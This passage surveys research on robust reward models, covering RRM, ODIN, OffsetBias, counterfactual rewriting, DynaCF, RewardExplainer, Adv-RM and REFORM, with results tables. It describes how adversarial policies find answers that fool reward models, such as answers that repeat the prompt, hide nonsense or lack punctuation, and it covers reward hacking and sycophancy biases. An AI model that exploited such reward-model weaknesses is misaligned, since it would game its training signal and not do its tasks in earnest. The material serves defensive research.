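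*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) looked for answers that fool reward models and used RRM as one of the baseline attacks. An attack counts as successful if the reward model prefers the answer that a stronger "gold" model scores lower. The RRM attack never succeeded on 128 prompts. This suggests that an ordinary reward model is rarely fooled by an answer borrowed from another prompt, although 0 in 128 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

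Small departures from the topic are much harder to detect. Lu and colleagues made two longer versions of each good answer. One stayed on topic, and the other drifted slightly from the question but remained fluent and polite. A standard 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, which is chance. Their method raised this to 64.2%. It trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, and uses the reconstruction error as an extra signal when training the reward model. They didn't run this test on RRM, so it's unknown whether training on completely off-topic answers helps with slightly off-topic ones. It may not, because an answer drawn at random from a large dataset will seldom come from a closely related prompt.

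A developer could instead borrow answers from similar prompts, like those in Contrast Instructions, on which reward models scored close to chance. Those pairs would be harder, but their labels would be less reliable, because an answer borrowed from a nearly identical prompt may be as good as the prompt's own.

Comparisons across prompts can also teach finer distinctions if an annotator judges them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines preference annotations that compare answers to different prompts. Across two datasets and six base models, these annotations produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, mostly when the answers to each prompt were too similar to be informative. The advantage shrank when the answers were already diverse. RRM's added labels, by contrast, depend only on which prompt an answer came from and need no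 annotator.

So the added pairs probably teach a reward model very little about which of two decent answers is better. It has to learn that from the original pairs. The added pairs train it to take the prompt into account and discourage it from scoring answers by features that don't depend on the prompt.

### Effects on the policy

Liu and colleagues trained a standard pairwise reward model and an RRM from the same base model, Gemma-2-9b-it, and used each in two ways. The first was best-of-N, in which the reward model picked one of 8 or 64 answers. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one while keeping the policy close to where it started. To make the pairs, Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the best and the worst.

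They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval-2, where a language model compares each answer with one by GPT-4. The benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression with answer length as a variable to estimate how often the policy would win if length had no effect.

| Use of the reward model | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
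|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Standard | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Standard | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Standard | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

After DPO, the RRM policy has a length-controlled win rate of 52.49%, compared with 33.46% for the standard policy. The raw win rate rose by only 2.2 points, so most of the 19-point gain comes from the correction for length. The RRM policy does slightly better than the standard one with answers that are 29% shorter. This is a real improvement, particularly if the judge likes long answers, but it is closer to similar quality at a much shorter length than to a 19-point jump in quality. The best-of-64 result is stronger, with a raw gain of 5.4 points and answers 41% shorter. It is also encouraging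 that the RRM picks did not get longer when N rose from 8 to 64, since any leftover length bias should show up there.

Liu and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with reward models trained from the smaller Gemma-2-2b-it, which ranked answers from the same 9-billion-parameter policy. With best-of-64, the small standard model reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.32%, compared with 40.52% for the large one. The large standard model was therefore unusually length-biased, which left RRM more to correct. RRM still improved the small model substantially, raising its length-controlled win rate to 60.42% and its raw win rate from 52.23% to 56.50%.

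Singhal and colleagues' earlier, simpler version gave mixed results with PPO. In simulated comparisons with the standard PPO policy, the policy trained with added pairs won 58% of the time on Stack, with answers of almost the same length, and 49% on WebGPT, with answers 40% shorter. On RLCD it won only 44%, and its answers were longer (112 tokens against 94). Liu and colleagues used larger and more varied data and many more added pairs, any of which could explain their better results. They didn't test RRM with PPO or another online reinforcement learning algorithm, which would give the policy more opportunity to find any remaining bias.

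### Planting a cue on purpose

Length is partly a legitimate sign of quality, so Liu and colleagues also tested a cue that has nothing to do with quality. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, then trained a standard model and an RRM on this data. Next, they sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval-2 prompt, added the phrase to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them, and counted how often each reward model picked an answer containing it. A model unaffected by the phrase should pick such answers about as often as they occur.

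RRM showed a weaker preference for the phrase than the standard model did. The same happened with an emoji in a second test, in which some chosen answers were made bold and some were given the emoji. All the candidates in these tests were on topic, so a model that had learned to ignore the phrase only in off-topic answers would have failed. This is the best evidence that the method works on cues that nobody has listed, since the augmented pairs are constructed without reference to the phrase. However, the test favours the method because the phrase was placed at random. It therefore had no connection with quality or with the prompt, which the causal graph assumes of an artifact but which is seldom true of real cues.

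### Separating length inside the model

The main alternative that Liu and colleagues tested changes the model instead of the data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs computed from the same internal features, a quality reward $r^Q$ and a length reward $r^L$. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the preferences through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An added term sorts length into the right output:

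$$\left|\rho\big(r^Q,\ell\big)\right|-\rho\big(r^L,\ell\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is a reward's correlation with answer length across a training batch. Minimising this term pushes the quality reward's correlation towards zero and the length reward's towards one. A further term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal, so that they draw on different features. After training, the developer discards the length output and gives the policy only $r^Q$.

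On a test set of human-ranked conversations, ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, ODIN still seems to favour longer answers. It was right 82.4% of the time when the chosen answer was the longer one (86.8% for the standard model), but 45.4% of the time when it was the shorter one (39.3%). Since the chosen answer was longer in 66% of the pairs, ODIN must have picked the longer answer in about 73% of them, compared with about 78% for the standard model. The correlation covers answers to many different prompts at once, so it can be near zero even if the model favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

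Liu and colleagues trained ODIN with their own data and base model and compared the DPO policies. They also trained an RRM without the tie pairs. In MT-Bench, the other benchmark used, a judge gives each answer in a two-turn conversation a score out of 10.

| Reward model | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.27 | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
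| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

ODIN and RRM are roughly level on MT-Bench, where the gap of 0.08 means little. RRM leads on AlpacaEval-2 by 4.2 points with length control and 6.2 without, but Liu and colleagues give no error estimates, so the size of this lead is uncertain. By dealing with length alone, ODIN achieves all of RRM's improvement over the standard model on MT-Bench and 15 of the 19 points on the length-controlled measure. For a developer whose only known problem is length, ODIN is the simpler choice, because it adds one output and no data, while RRM trained on more than three times as many examples. But ODIN needs a cue that someone has identified and can measure, and it would have done nothing about the planted phrase.

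Removing the ties had little effect. The length-controlled win rate fell by 0.8 points and the MT-Bench score rose by 0.13. This is unsurprising, because the eight pairs with a winner already balance each answer's wins and losses. But it weakens the causal proof as an explanation of why RRM works, because the ties supply the examples in which the same two answers get a different label under a different prompt. A developer with a Bradley–Terry model can probably leave out the ties and keep the standard loss.

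## Rewriting answers to counter a named bias

Borrowed answers can't balance some cues, such as agreement with the user's opinion. A more direct method is to name the unwanted feature, write poor answers that display it, and train the reward model on pairs in which those answers are labeled rejected. A few hundred pairs can be enough to change the model's scores, but the method only works for features that someone has already identified.

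### One pair from prompt to label

Suppose the named bias is jargon, meaning technical language that the reader doesn't need. The prompt, which comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, asks about the health benefits of regular exercise. An existing preference pair might look like this:

- Chosen: "Exercise lowers blood pressure, strengthens bones and lifts your mood. Half an hour of brisk walking a day is enough to help."
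- Rejected: "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight."

The developer turns it into a training pair against jargon in four steps:

1. Check that neither answer already contains jargon.
2. Have a language model rewrite the rejected answer in technical terms and keep its content. The new version claims, among other things, that physical activity "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".
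3. Pair the untouched chosen answer with the rewrite, and label the rewrite rejected.
4. Fine-tune the reward model on many such pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, often mixed with ordinary preference data.

If the reward model scores the original chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the model gives jargon a bonus of 1.5 points, the chosen answer leads by only 0.5 on the new pair and the loss is 0.47. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the jargon bonus or by giving more credit to the content of the chosen answer.

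When the developer rewrites the rejected answer, the label probably stays correct, because people already judged that answer worse and unnecessary jargon is unlikely to improve it. The developer could instead add jargon to a copy of the chosen answer and label the copy rejected. That pair would isolate the cue better, but its label would be wrong whenever readers liked the addition, as they often do when it is a list.

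The method has two built-in risks. In the added pairs, jargon occurs only in losing answers, so a reward model trained on enough of these pairs could learn to penalize jargon even when a specialist has asked for it. The rewriter's own habits also occur only in losing answers, so the model could learn to penalize those habits instead of jargon.

### OffsetBias: attractive answers with errors in them

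Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) introduced an early and influential dataset of this kind in *OffsetBias*. They ran several judges on existing test sets, studied the mistakes, guessed which feature had misled the judge, and tested each guess on further examples. This left them with six types of bias. For each type, they collected or wrote test cases in which the worse answer displays the bias. The full collection, EvalBiasBench, has 80 cases. In one, the question is whether exercise is good for mental health. The worse answer cites a 2019 study and claims that exercise can even cure symptoms, while the better one makes a modest claim without a citation.

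They first tried to make training pairs by asking GPT-4 for wrong answers that displayed a given bias, but found it hard to get answers of the right difficulty. So they asked for errors instead and let GPT-4's fluent style supply the attraction. They used two methods:

- Off-topic answers: GPT-4 writes a prompt that resembles the original but asks for something else, then answers it. For a prompt about ten ways to save energy, the rejected answer is a long, polished list of ways to save water. The chosen answer comes from a weaker model or from the source dataset.
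- Erroneous answers: GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes a convincing answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact, a missing part or an irrelevant digression. The chosen answer comes from the source dataset.

The off-topic method makes a harder version of RRM's pairs by borrowing the answer from a closely related prompt. Park and colleagues removed answers that turned out to be correct and pairs that two existing judges already got right, which left 8,504 pairs.

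They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as a judge twice, once on 268,000 ordinary examples ("base data") and once on the same examples plus the new pairs. They also added the pairs to the training of a scalar reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. To keep the reward model from forgetting its earlier training, they trained an intermediate model and merged its weights with those of the original. The table gives accuracy on EvalBiasBench.

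| Bias type | What the worse answer does | Judge: base data → with OffsetBias | Reward model: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Runs longer | 76.5% → 85.3% | 41.2% → 82.4% |
| Concreteness | Adds citations, figures or technical terms | 92.9% → 100% | 100% → 92.9% |
| Empty reference | Invents a text that the prompt mentions but doesn't include | 34.6% → 92.3% | 53.8% → 46.2% |
| Content continuation | Continues the input text instead of following the instruction | 83.3% → 95.8% | 91.7% → 100% |
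| Nested instruction | Answers a question inside the input text | 29.2% → 50.0% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Familiar knowledge | Gives a well-known fact or saying instead of what the prompt asks for | 75.0% → 83.3% | 91.7% → 58.3% |
| All | | 66.3% → 85.0% | 71.3% → 77.5% |

The judge's total rose from 66.3% to 85.0%, close to GPT-4o's 86.9%. It did worst on nested instructions, at 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, and next worst on familiar knowledge, at 83.3%. The samples are small, with only 12 to 17 test cases per category, each shown to the judge in both orders. Half of the overall gain comes from the 13 cases on empty references.

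The reward model improved on three types and got worse on the other three. On familiar knowledge, it fell from 11 correct cases out of 12 to 7. Park and colleagues suspect that their pairs don't cover every bias they identified. This is plausible because the pairs target errors, not the biases themselves.

On RewardBench, the reward model's Chat Hard score rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, while its Chat score fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. The Chat Hard gain probably overstates the general benefit, because many Chat Hard pairs resemble the off-topic pairs. When Park and colleagues left the off-topic pairs out of the judge's training, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2% on LLMBar, a benchmark with the same kind of test, but barely changed on two other benchmarks. Leaving out the pairs with erroneous answers lowered its accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three, so those pairs seem more broadly useful.

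Part of the gains may also have come simply from models learning to score GPT-4's style lower. GPT-4 had written many of the chosen answers in most preference datasets of the time, but in OffsetBias, GPT-4 and Claude wrote the rejected ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data is skewed against existing biases and recommend using it only alongside other preference data.

### Comparing a model's bias with people's

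*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj et al., ICLR 2026) compares a reward model's preference for each of five features with human choices, because people share some of these preferences, such as the one for lists. One of the five features is vagueness, which means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 prompts, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Each comparison pairs the two rewrites, so GPT-4o's editing habits should be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

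Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model prefers the version with the feature in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ record the human majority's choice in the same way. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Human skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with the feature, and it should be close to the human skew. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. It can be high even when the skews match. If people prefer the jargon version only in the first five of ten pairs and the model prefers it only in the last five, both skews are 50% but miscalibration is 100%.

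To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the four steps above to pairs from the Skywork collection, on which four open reward models had already been trained. They made 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature and fine-tuned those models for one feature at a time. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples to limit the shift away from natural data.

Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the absolute difference between model skew and human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. RewardBench scores barely changed. The averages hide a large split between features:

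| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon show a drop in miscalibration that chance is unlikely to explain. The result for length may be weak because the fine-tuning cut inputs off at 512 tokens, which hid some of the padding in long answers.

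The increases for structure and sycophancy are within the margin of error, but one would expect them from correcting a bias the models don't have. Before fine-tuning, the reward models preferred structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. Fine-tuning pushed both rates below the human ones. By a rough calculation, this overshoot accounts for at least a third of the remaining 10-point skew difference. Developers should therefore first measure skew against human choices, then make pairs only for features the model prefers more often than people do.

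Sycophancy would have been a better target in the three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges, which preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. But the fine-tuning experiment covered only the reward models, so it doesn't show whether added pairs would help the commercial models.

Developers usually want to treat several biases in one model. When Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, nearly as much as when each bias was treated separately. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 points.

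### What the remaining 32.5% means

After fine-tuning, the reward models still disagree with the human majority on about one in three test pairs. These disagreements include both falling for a bias and wrongly rejecting an answer that people liked. Every test pair contains a deliberately exaggerated feature, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary answers.

Some of the disagreement reflects noise in the human votes. On average, about 78% of annotators sided with the majority on a given pair, so a typical annotator would have a miscalibration of about 22%. Even that figure understates the annotators' miscalibration, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority and the calculation leaves out ties. Zero miscalibration is therefore an unrealistic target, and the gap between the reward models and a typical person is closer to 10 points than to 32.

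The remaining miscalibration seems to come from what the models can't learn from the added pairs. Fine-tuning reduced the skew for jargon from 47.5% to 21.7%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Miscalibration started above 50% and fell by 17 points, which leaves it at 33% or more. A model that picked the jargon version at random in 21.7% of pairs would disagree with people 33.5% of the time. So the fine-tuned models choose the jargon version about as often as people do, but there is little sign that they choose it in the same pairs. Always rejecting the jargon version would do better, with a miscalibration of 20.9%.

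This is unsurprising, because the answer with jargon is the rejected one in every counterfactual pair. To teach the exceptions, a developer would need pairs in which the technical answer is preferred, for example when a doctor asks for the mechanism. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model record whether each prompt was technical, which could help to find such cases, but they made no counterfactual pairs in which the preferred answer used jargon.

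### Rule-based edits that change a pair's weight

Free rewriting by a language model can change more than the intended feature. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind RRM) instead uses fixed rules to remove superficially appealing features from the chosen answer. The rules strip headings and bullet points, shorten redundant text, cut repeated sentences and replace confident or flattering stock phrases with neutral ones. Mathematical answers must keep all their numbers and at least 85% of their tokens, and code has similar protections.

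The edited answers don't become training examples. DynaCF uses them to measure how much the reward model's preference depends on surface features, and gives the original pair less weight if the dependence is strong. Let $m$ be the model's margin on a pair, meaning the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. Let $m_k$ be the margin after edit $k$, out of $K$ edits. The sensitivity $s$ and the weight $w$ are

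$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k|+\mu\,\frac{\text{number of edits with } m_k<0}{K}, \qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

The second term of $s$ penalizes edits that reverse the preference, with a strength set by $\mu$. The pair then contributes $-w\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss.

Suppose the margin is 1.0 and two edits change it to 0.8 and 0.6. The average change is 0.3, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the edits instead change the margin to 0.4 and −0.2, the average change is 0.9, the reversal adds a penalty, and the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. The formula uses absolute changes, so a pair also loses weight if removing the padding makes the chosen answer score higher. That seems undesirable, because the model isn't relying on the padding there.

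Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on human preference data, with and without the weights. The Hard split of RM-Bench contains the pairs where style least reliably indicates the better answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: standard → DynaCF | Qwen3-8B: standard → DynaCF |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% → 73.1% | 72.2% → 74.2% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 41.3% → 50.0% | 49.8% → 54.4% |
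| RewardBench | 83.2% → 85.5% | 86.9% → 87.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% → 66.1% | 67.9% → 68.0% |

The gains on the Hard split are large, and scores on the Easy split hardly changed. But 50.0% is only chance level, so the smaller model went from usually preferring the worse answer in the Hard pairs to having no useful preference. The larger model gained less everywhere and almost nothing on RewardBench 2. Without error estimates, it's hard to tell whether gains of less than a point are real.

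The result depended heavily on when the weights were computed. When the team computed them once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's overall RM-Bench score was 66.4%, below the 69.0% of standard training. An untrained reward model has not learned stable preferences, so its sensitivity to an edit is mostly noise. Recomputing the weights throughout training, after a short warm-up, raised the score to 73.1% and required about 12% more computation.

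Liu and colleagues also tried training on the edited pairs, with the edited chosen answer still labelled better. The average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% with more weight on these pairs. Both are still above the 71.9% from standard training. The comparison is evidence against adding stripped-down chosen answers, but it doesn't test the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who add rejected answers that display the bias.

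### Having a model find the biases

All these projects depend on people to decide what to look for. *RewardExplainer*, a paper from September 2026, automates that step by training a language model to explain a reward model's scores. The explainer receives a prompt and two answers and writes short descriptions of behaviours that may have led the reward model to score one answer higher.

The explainer first learns from explanations by GPT-4o. In a second round, it proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 answer pairs. A separate language model tests each explanation by adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. The explainer then trains with DPO on pairs of passing and failing explanations. Even after this training, fewer than half of its explanations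 passed both tests.

A behaviour can pass the test without being a bias. One prompt in the paper asks why cattle can fly, and adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer rightly raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. To separate biases from good qualities, the procedure keeps an explanation only if the reward model also disagreed with the human preference on that pair. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the remaining explanations. For RM-Mistral-7B, 50 pairs of answers yielded the list of six biases, which also includes restating the user's context, broadening the scope of the answer and wording advice more assertively.

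GPT-4o then rewrites rejected answers to display each bias, and a second call checks the rewrites. Only about a quarter of those for RM-Mistral-7B passed. The check left 811, 775 and 528 pairs for the three reward models in the study, which were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

Unlike the other studies of rewriting, the paper includes a control model fine-tuned on the same total amount of ordinary data. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the original model, the control, and the model trained on the targeted pairs, in that order. The first two benchmarks test resistance to reward hacking and bias, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

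| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 70.2 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 62.6 → 65.1 → 70.4 | 58.6 → 59.4 → 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 → 76.2 → 78.7 | 69.0 → 70.1 → 74.5 | 63.5 → 61.6 → 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 → 77.6 → 78.0 | 75.8 → 76.4 → 76.6 | 70.7 → 71.5 → 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. For the two older models, the targeted pairs added 3.1 and 2.5 points on that benchmark, and 5.3 and 4.4 points on JudgeBiasBench. Those are useful gains from under a thousand pairs. For the newer Skywork model, the advantage over the control on RewardHackBench is about four test items out of 967 (inferred from the percentages), so it may be due to chance.

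Bharadwaj and colleagues had no such control and compared their fine-tuned models only with the originals, so ordinary fine-tuning might have produced some of the same improvement.

### Biases that nobody has named

The main objection to this approach is that it corrects only the biases researchers have listed, and fixing one can strengthen another. The list also depends on who is looking and how. In 2024, Park and colleagues considered a bias towards bullet points but left it off their list because the pattern didn't consistently reduce their judges' accuracy, but later teams put formatting near the top of theirs.

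Automatic discovery is a partial answer, because the search is less open-ended than it first appears. Three of the six biases found in RM-Mistral-7B (restating the user's context, broadening the scope and quantifying uncertainty) are more specific than anything on the earlier lists. The other three are close to the typical shortcuts named in the prompt used to train the explainer (length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language and confidence). The explainer's training data also included the test pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

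The filter also covers only pairs where the reward model disagrees with people, so it will tend to miss a bias that the model learned from its annotators. And a model still has to judge which behaviours are undesirable. Treating quantified uncertainty as undesirable is doubtful, because a good answer should often contain an honest range. If the training pairs always label such answers as rejected, a reward model could learn to prefer overconfidence.

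OffsetBias suggests asking a strong model for errors rather than biases and letting it make the errors attractive. This method needs no list of biases, and it improved the judge on all six bias types. But the reward model got worse on three of them, which shows that the method covers a particular bias only by chance.

This kind of discovery also relies on existing answers, whereas a policy in training will produce new ones. None of the four projects trained a policy against its improved reward model, so there is no direct evidence yet that fixing named biases reduces reward hacking.

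## Searching for answers the reward model scores wrongly

Instead of naming a bias and writing answers that display it, a developer can search for new answers that the reward model gets wrong and add them to the training data with the right label. Nobody has to guess the type of error in advance. The hard part is the label. A high reward doesn't show that an answer is bad, so the search needs other evidence of quality, and asking people about every candidate would be slow and expensive. (For a verifier, the reference answer can settle the matter.)

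### Training a policy to attack the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, use a second reward model as evidence. Their method, Adv-RM, starts with the target model $R_1$ and the second model $R_2$, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average reward that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacking policy to maximise

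$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ makes the second case always worth less than the first, and the team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ matters because a small one can reward answers that both models score well. Suppose the threshold is 0, one answer scores 4 on $R_1$ and 1 on $R_2$, and another scores 0.5 and −2. With $\lambda=1$, the first answer earns 3 and the second 2.5, so the policy would learn to write answers like the first. With $\lambda=10$, they earn −6 and 20.5, so the policy would instead look for answers that $R_2$ scores very low and $R_1$ still scores above average. In a test with simulated preferences, giving both models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

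Disagreement between two reward models is only sometimes a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with a gold reward model's score was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger. They therefore keep an answer only if $R_1$ scores it above the threshold and the disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.

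Researchers attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but human annotators judged it worse. The success rate was 100% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, on about 50 answers each. The Skywork model rewarded answers that only repeated the prompt, the Llama model did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4 gave high scores to text without punctuation, a bias few people would have predicted. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so each model needs its own search.

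Automatic judges rated fewer of the answers as bad. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 24% with Llama 405B. The answers may have fooled the judges too, as Bukharin and colleagues suggest, but a gap this wide is a reason to have people read a sample before training on the rest.

### Two rounds of retraining

The attacker's answer becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair. The chosen answer is an ordinary one from the starting policy, with an above-average reward. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model, add what they find, and train again. They stop after two rounds because the attack no longer works.

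Adding more pairs made the resulting policies worse. The team suspects that the attacker's answers are too similar, so adding many of them leads to overfitting.

In the synthetic setting, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data, and 8-billion-parameter reward models learned from those labels. Policies trained with Adv-RM reached only a slightly higher peak gold score than the baselines, but they showed little reward hacking afterwards. With real preference data, Adv-RM policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model, judged on 128 held-out prompts. RRM was a strong baseline here but less stable than Adv-RM. A developer could use both methods together.

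The main benefit is therefore that training can run longer before quality starts to fall. This matters most when the developer cannot reliably detect the decline. A developer who can measure quality independently could stop an ordinary run at its peak and lose little.

An ordinary benchmark would have shown little of this. The RewardBench average rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. Chat Hard improved by 2.9 points, or about 13 pairs, and Chat fell by 1.1 points, or four pairs.

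### Steering an answer token by token

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) labels each answer as good or bad according to which policy wrote it. A policy trained on the original preferences should write good answers, and one trained on the same data with every label flipped should write bad ones. The method, REFORM, then uses the reward model to steer the writing towards answers that the reward model will score wrongly.

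To write a bad answer with a high reward, REFORM takes the flipped policy $\pi^-$ and lists its five most probable next tokens, $V_5$. It adds each one to the unfinished answer $y_{<i}$, scores the result, and picks

$$y(i)=\arg\max_{v\in V_5}\big[r(x,[y_{<i},v])+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i})\big]$$

The second term favours likely tokens, which keeps the text readable, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. REFORM writes good answers with low rewards by using the ordinary policy and searching for the lowest reward instead. Reward models learn from complete answers, so their scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

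REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work by Pathmanathan found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. A new good answer counts as a failure if it scores below the pair's rejected answer, and a new bad answer counts as one if it scores above the chosen answer. REFORM makes a new pair from each failure by substituting a good answer for the chosen one or a bad answer for the rejected one. It then trains the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together.

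Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with Mistral 7B on two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data (42,537 training pairs) and BeaverTails (75,077). They compared its search with two baselines that write counterfactual answers without consulting the reward model: one makes random changes, and the other asks a large language model to alter named attributes. Both baselines found bad answers that the reward model overrated, but they rarely found good answers that it underrated. REFORM found both kinds, though it missed many overrated answers. It found more of them when it considered ten tokens instead of five, but the text became harder to read. Each method had only one attempt per example because of cost, so the baselines might do better with more.

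The robustness test used preferred test answers that were either padded or had their harmful words capitalised, repeated or misspelled. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy under these edits than standard ones, though they did slightly worse with capitals. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test is close to the training data: the failures found by the search and used in training also included padding, odd capitals and misspellings.

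Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Helpful–Harmless and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs per dataset, the drops are about three and nine pairs, which chance could explain. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone, instead of retraining on the full mixture, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, which is close to guessing. Using the new BeaverTails model for best-of-16 selection, PPO or DPO gave answers that were about as harmless as before, or slightly more so.

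The labels are the weak point of REFORM. A policy trained on human preferences can still write a bad answer, especially when it is steered towards low rewards, and the low reward may then be correct. The original labels can also be wrong. In one published example, the original chosen answer helps with a cyberattack, while the generated "good" answer is a garbled refusal with a much lower reward. The reward model may have scored the refusal low because the training data rewards compliance with such requests, rather than because of the strange spelling. Gemini and GPT-4 rated samples of the generated answers, but no human checked the pairs before training. Pathmanathan and Huang themselves suggest a further round of human labelling.

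### What happens when the search starts again

Adv-RM's attack failed after two rounds, which shows that the model resists that attack, but a different search may still find errors. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's models against standard attacks from other research. They studied the question with their own reward models, trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

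Each search edits a rejected answer for up to 512 steps, until it outscores the chosen one. Another test inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen answer and checks whether the answer's score rises. The table compares a standard reward model with one trained on several kinds of distorted input at once. Each cell gives the success rate and, where relevant, the average number of steps, counting a failed search as 512.

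| Search | Included in training? | Standard model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | Yes | 93.3% (98 steps) | 62.7% (276 steps) |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Yes | 95.3% (94 steps) | 64.7% (272 steps) |
| Word swaps proposed by another language model | No | 99.3% (49 steps) | 97.0% (83 steps) |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | Yes | 2.3% | 0.03% |

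Of the searches tested, word swaps come closest to an attack the retrained model hadn't seen. They took about 70% more steps against that model but still succeeded 97% of the time, so retraining gives some protection against an unfamiliar attack, mostly by slowing it down. Training on paraphrases alone, as Wu and colleagues proposed, gave little protection, and the three editing searches still succeeded 93% to 99% of the time.

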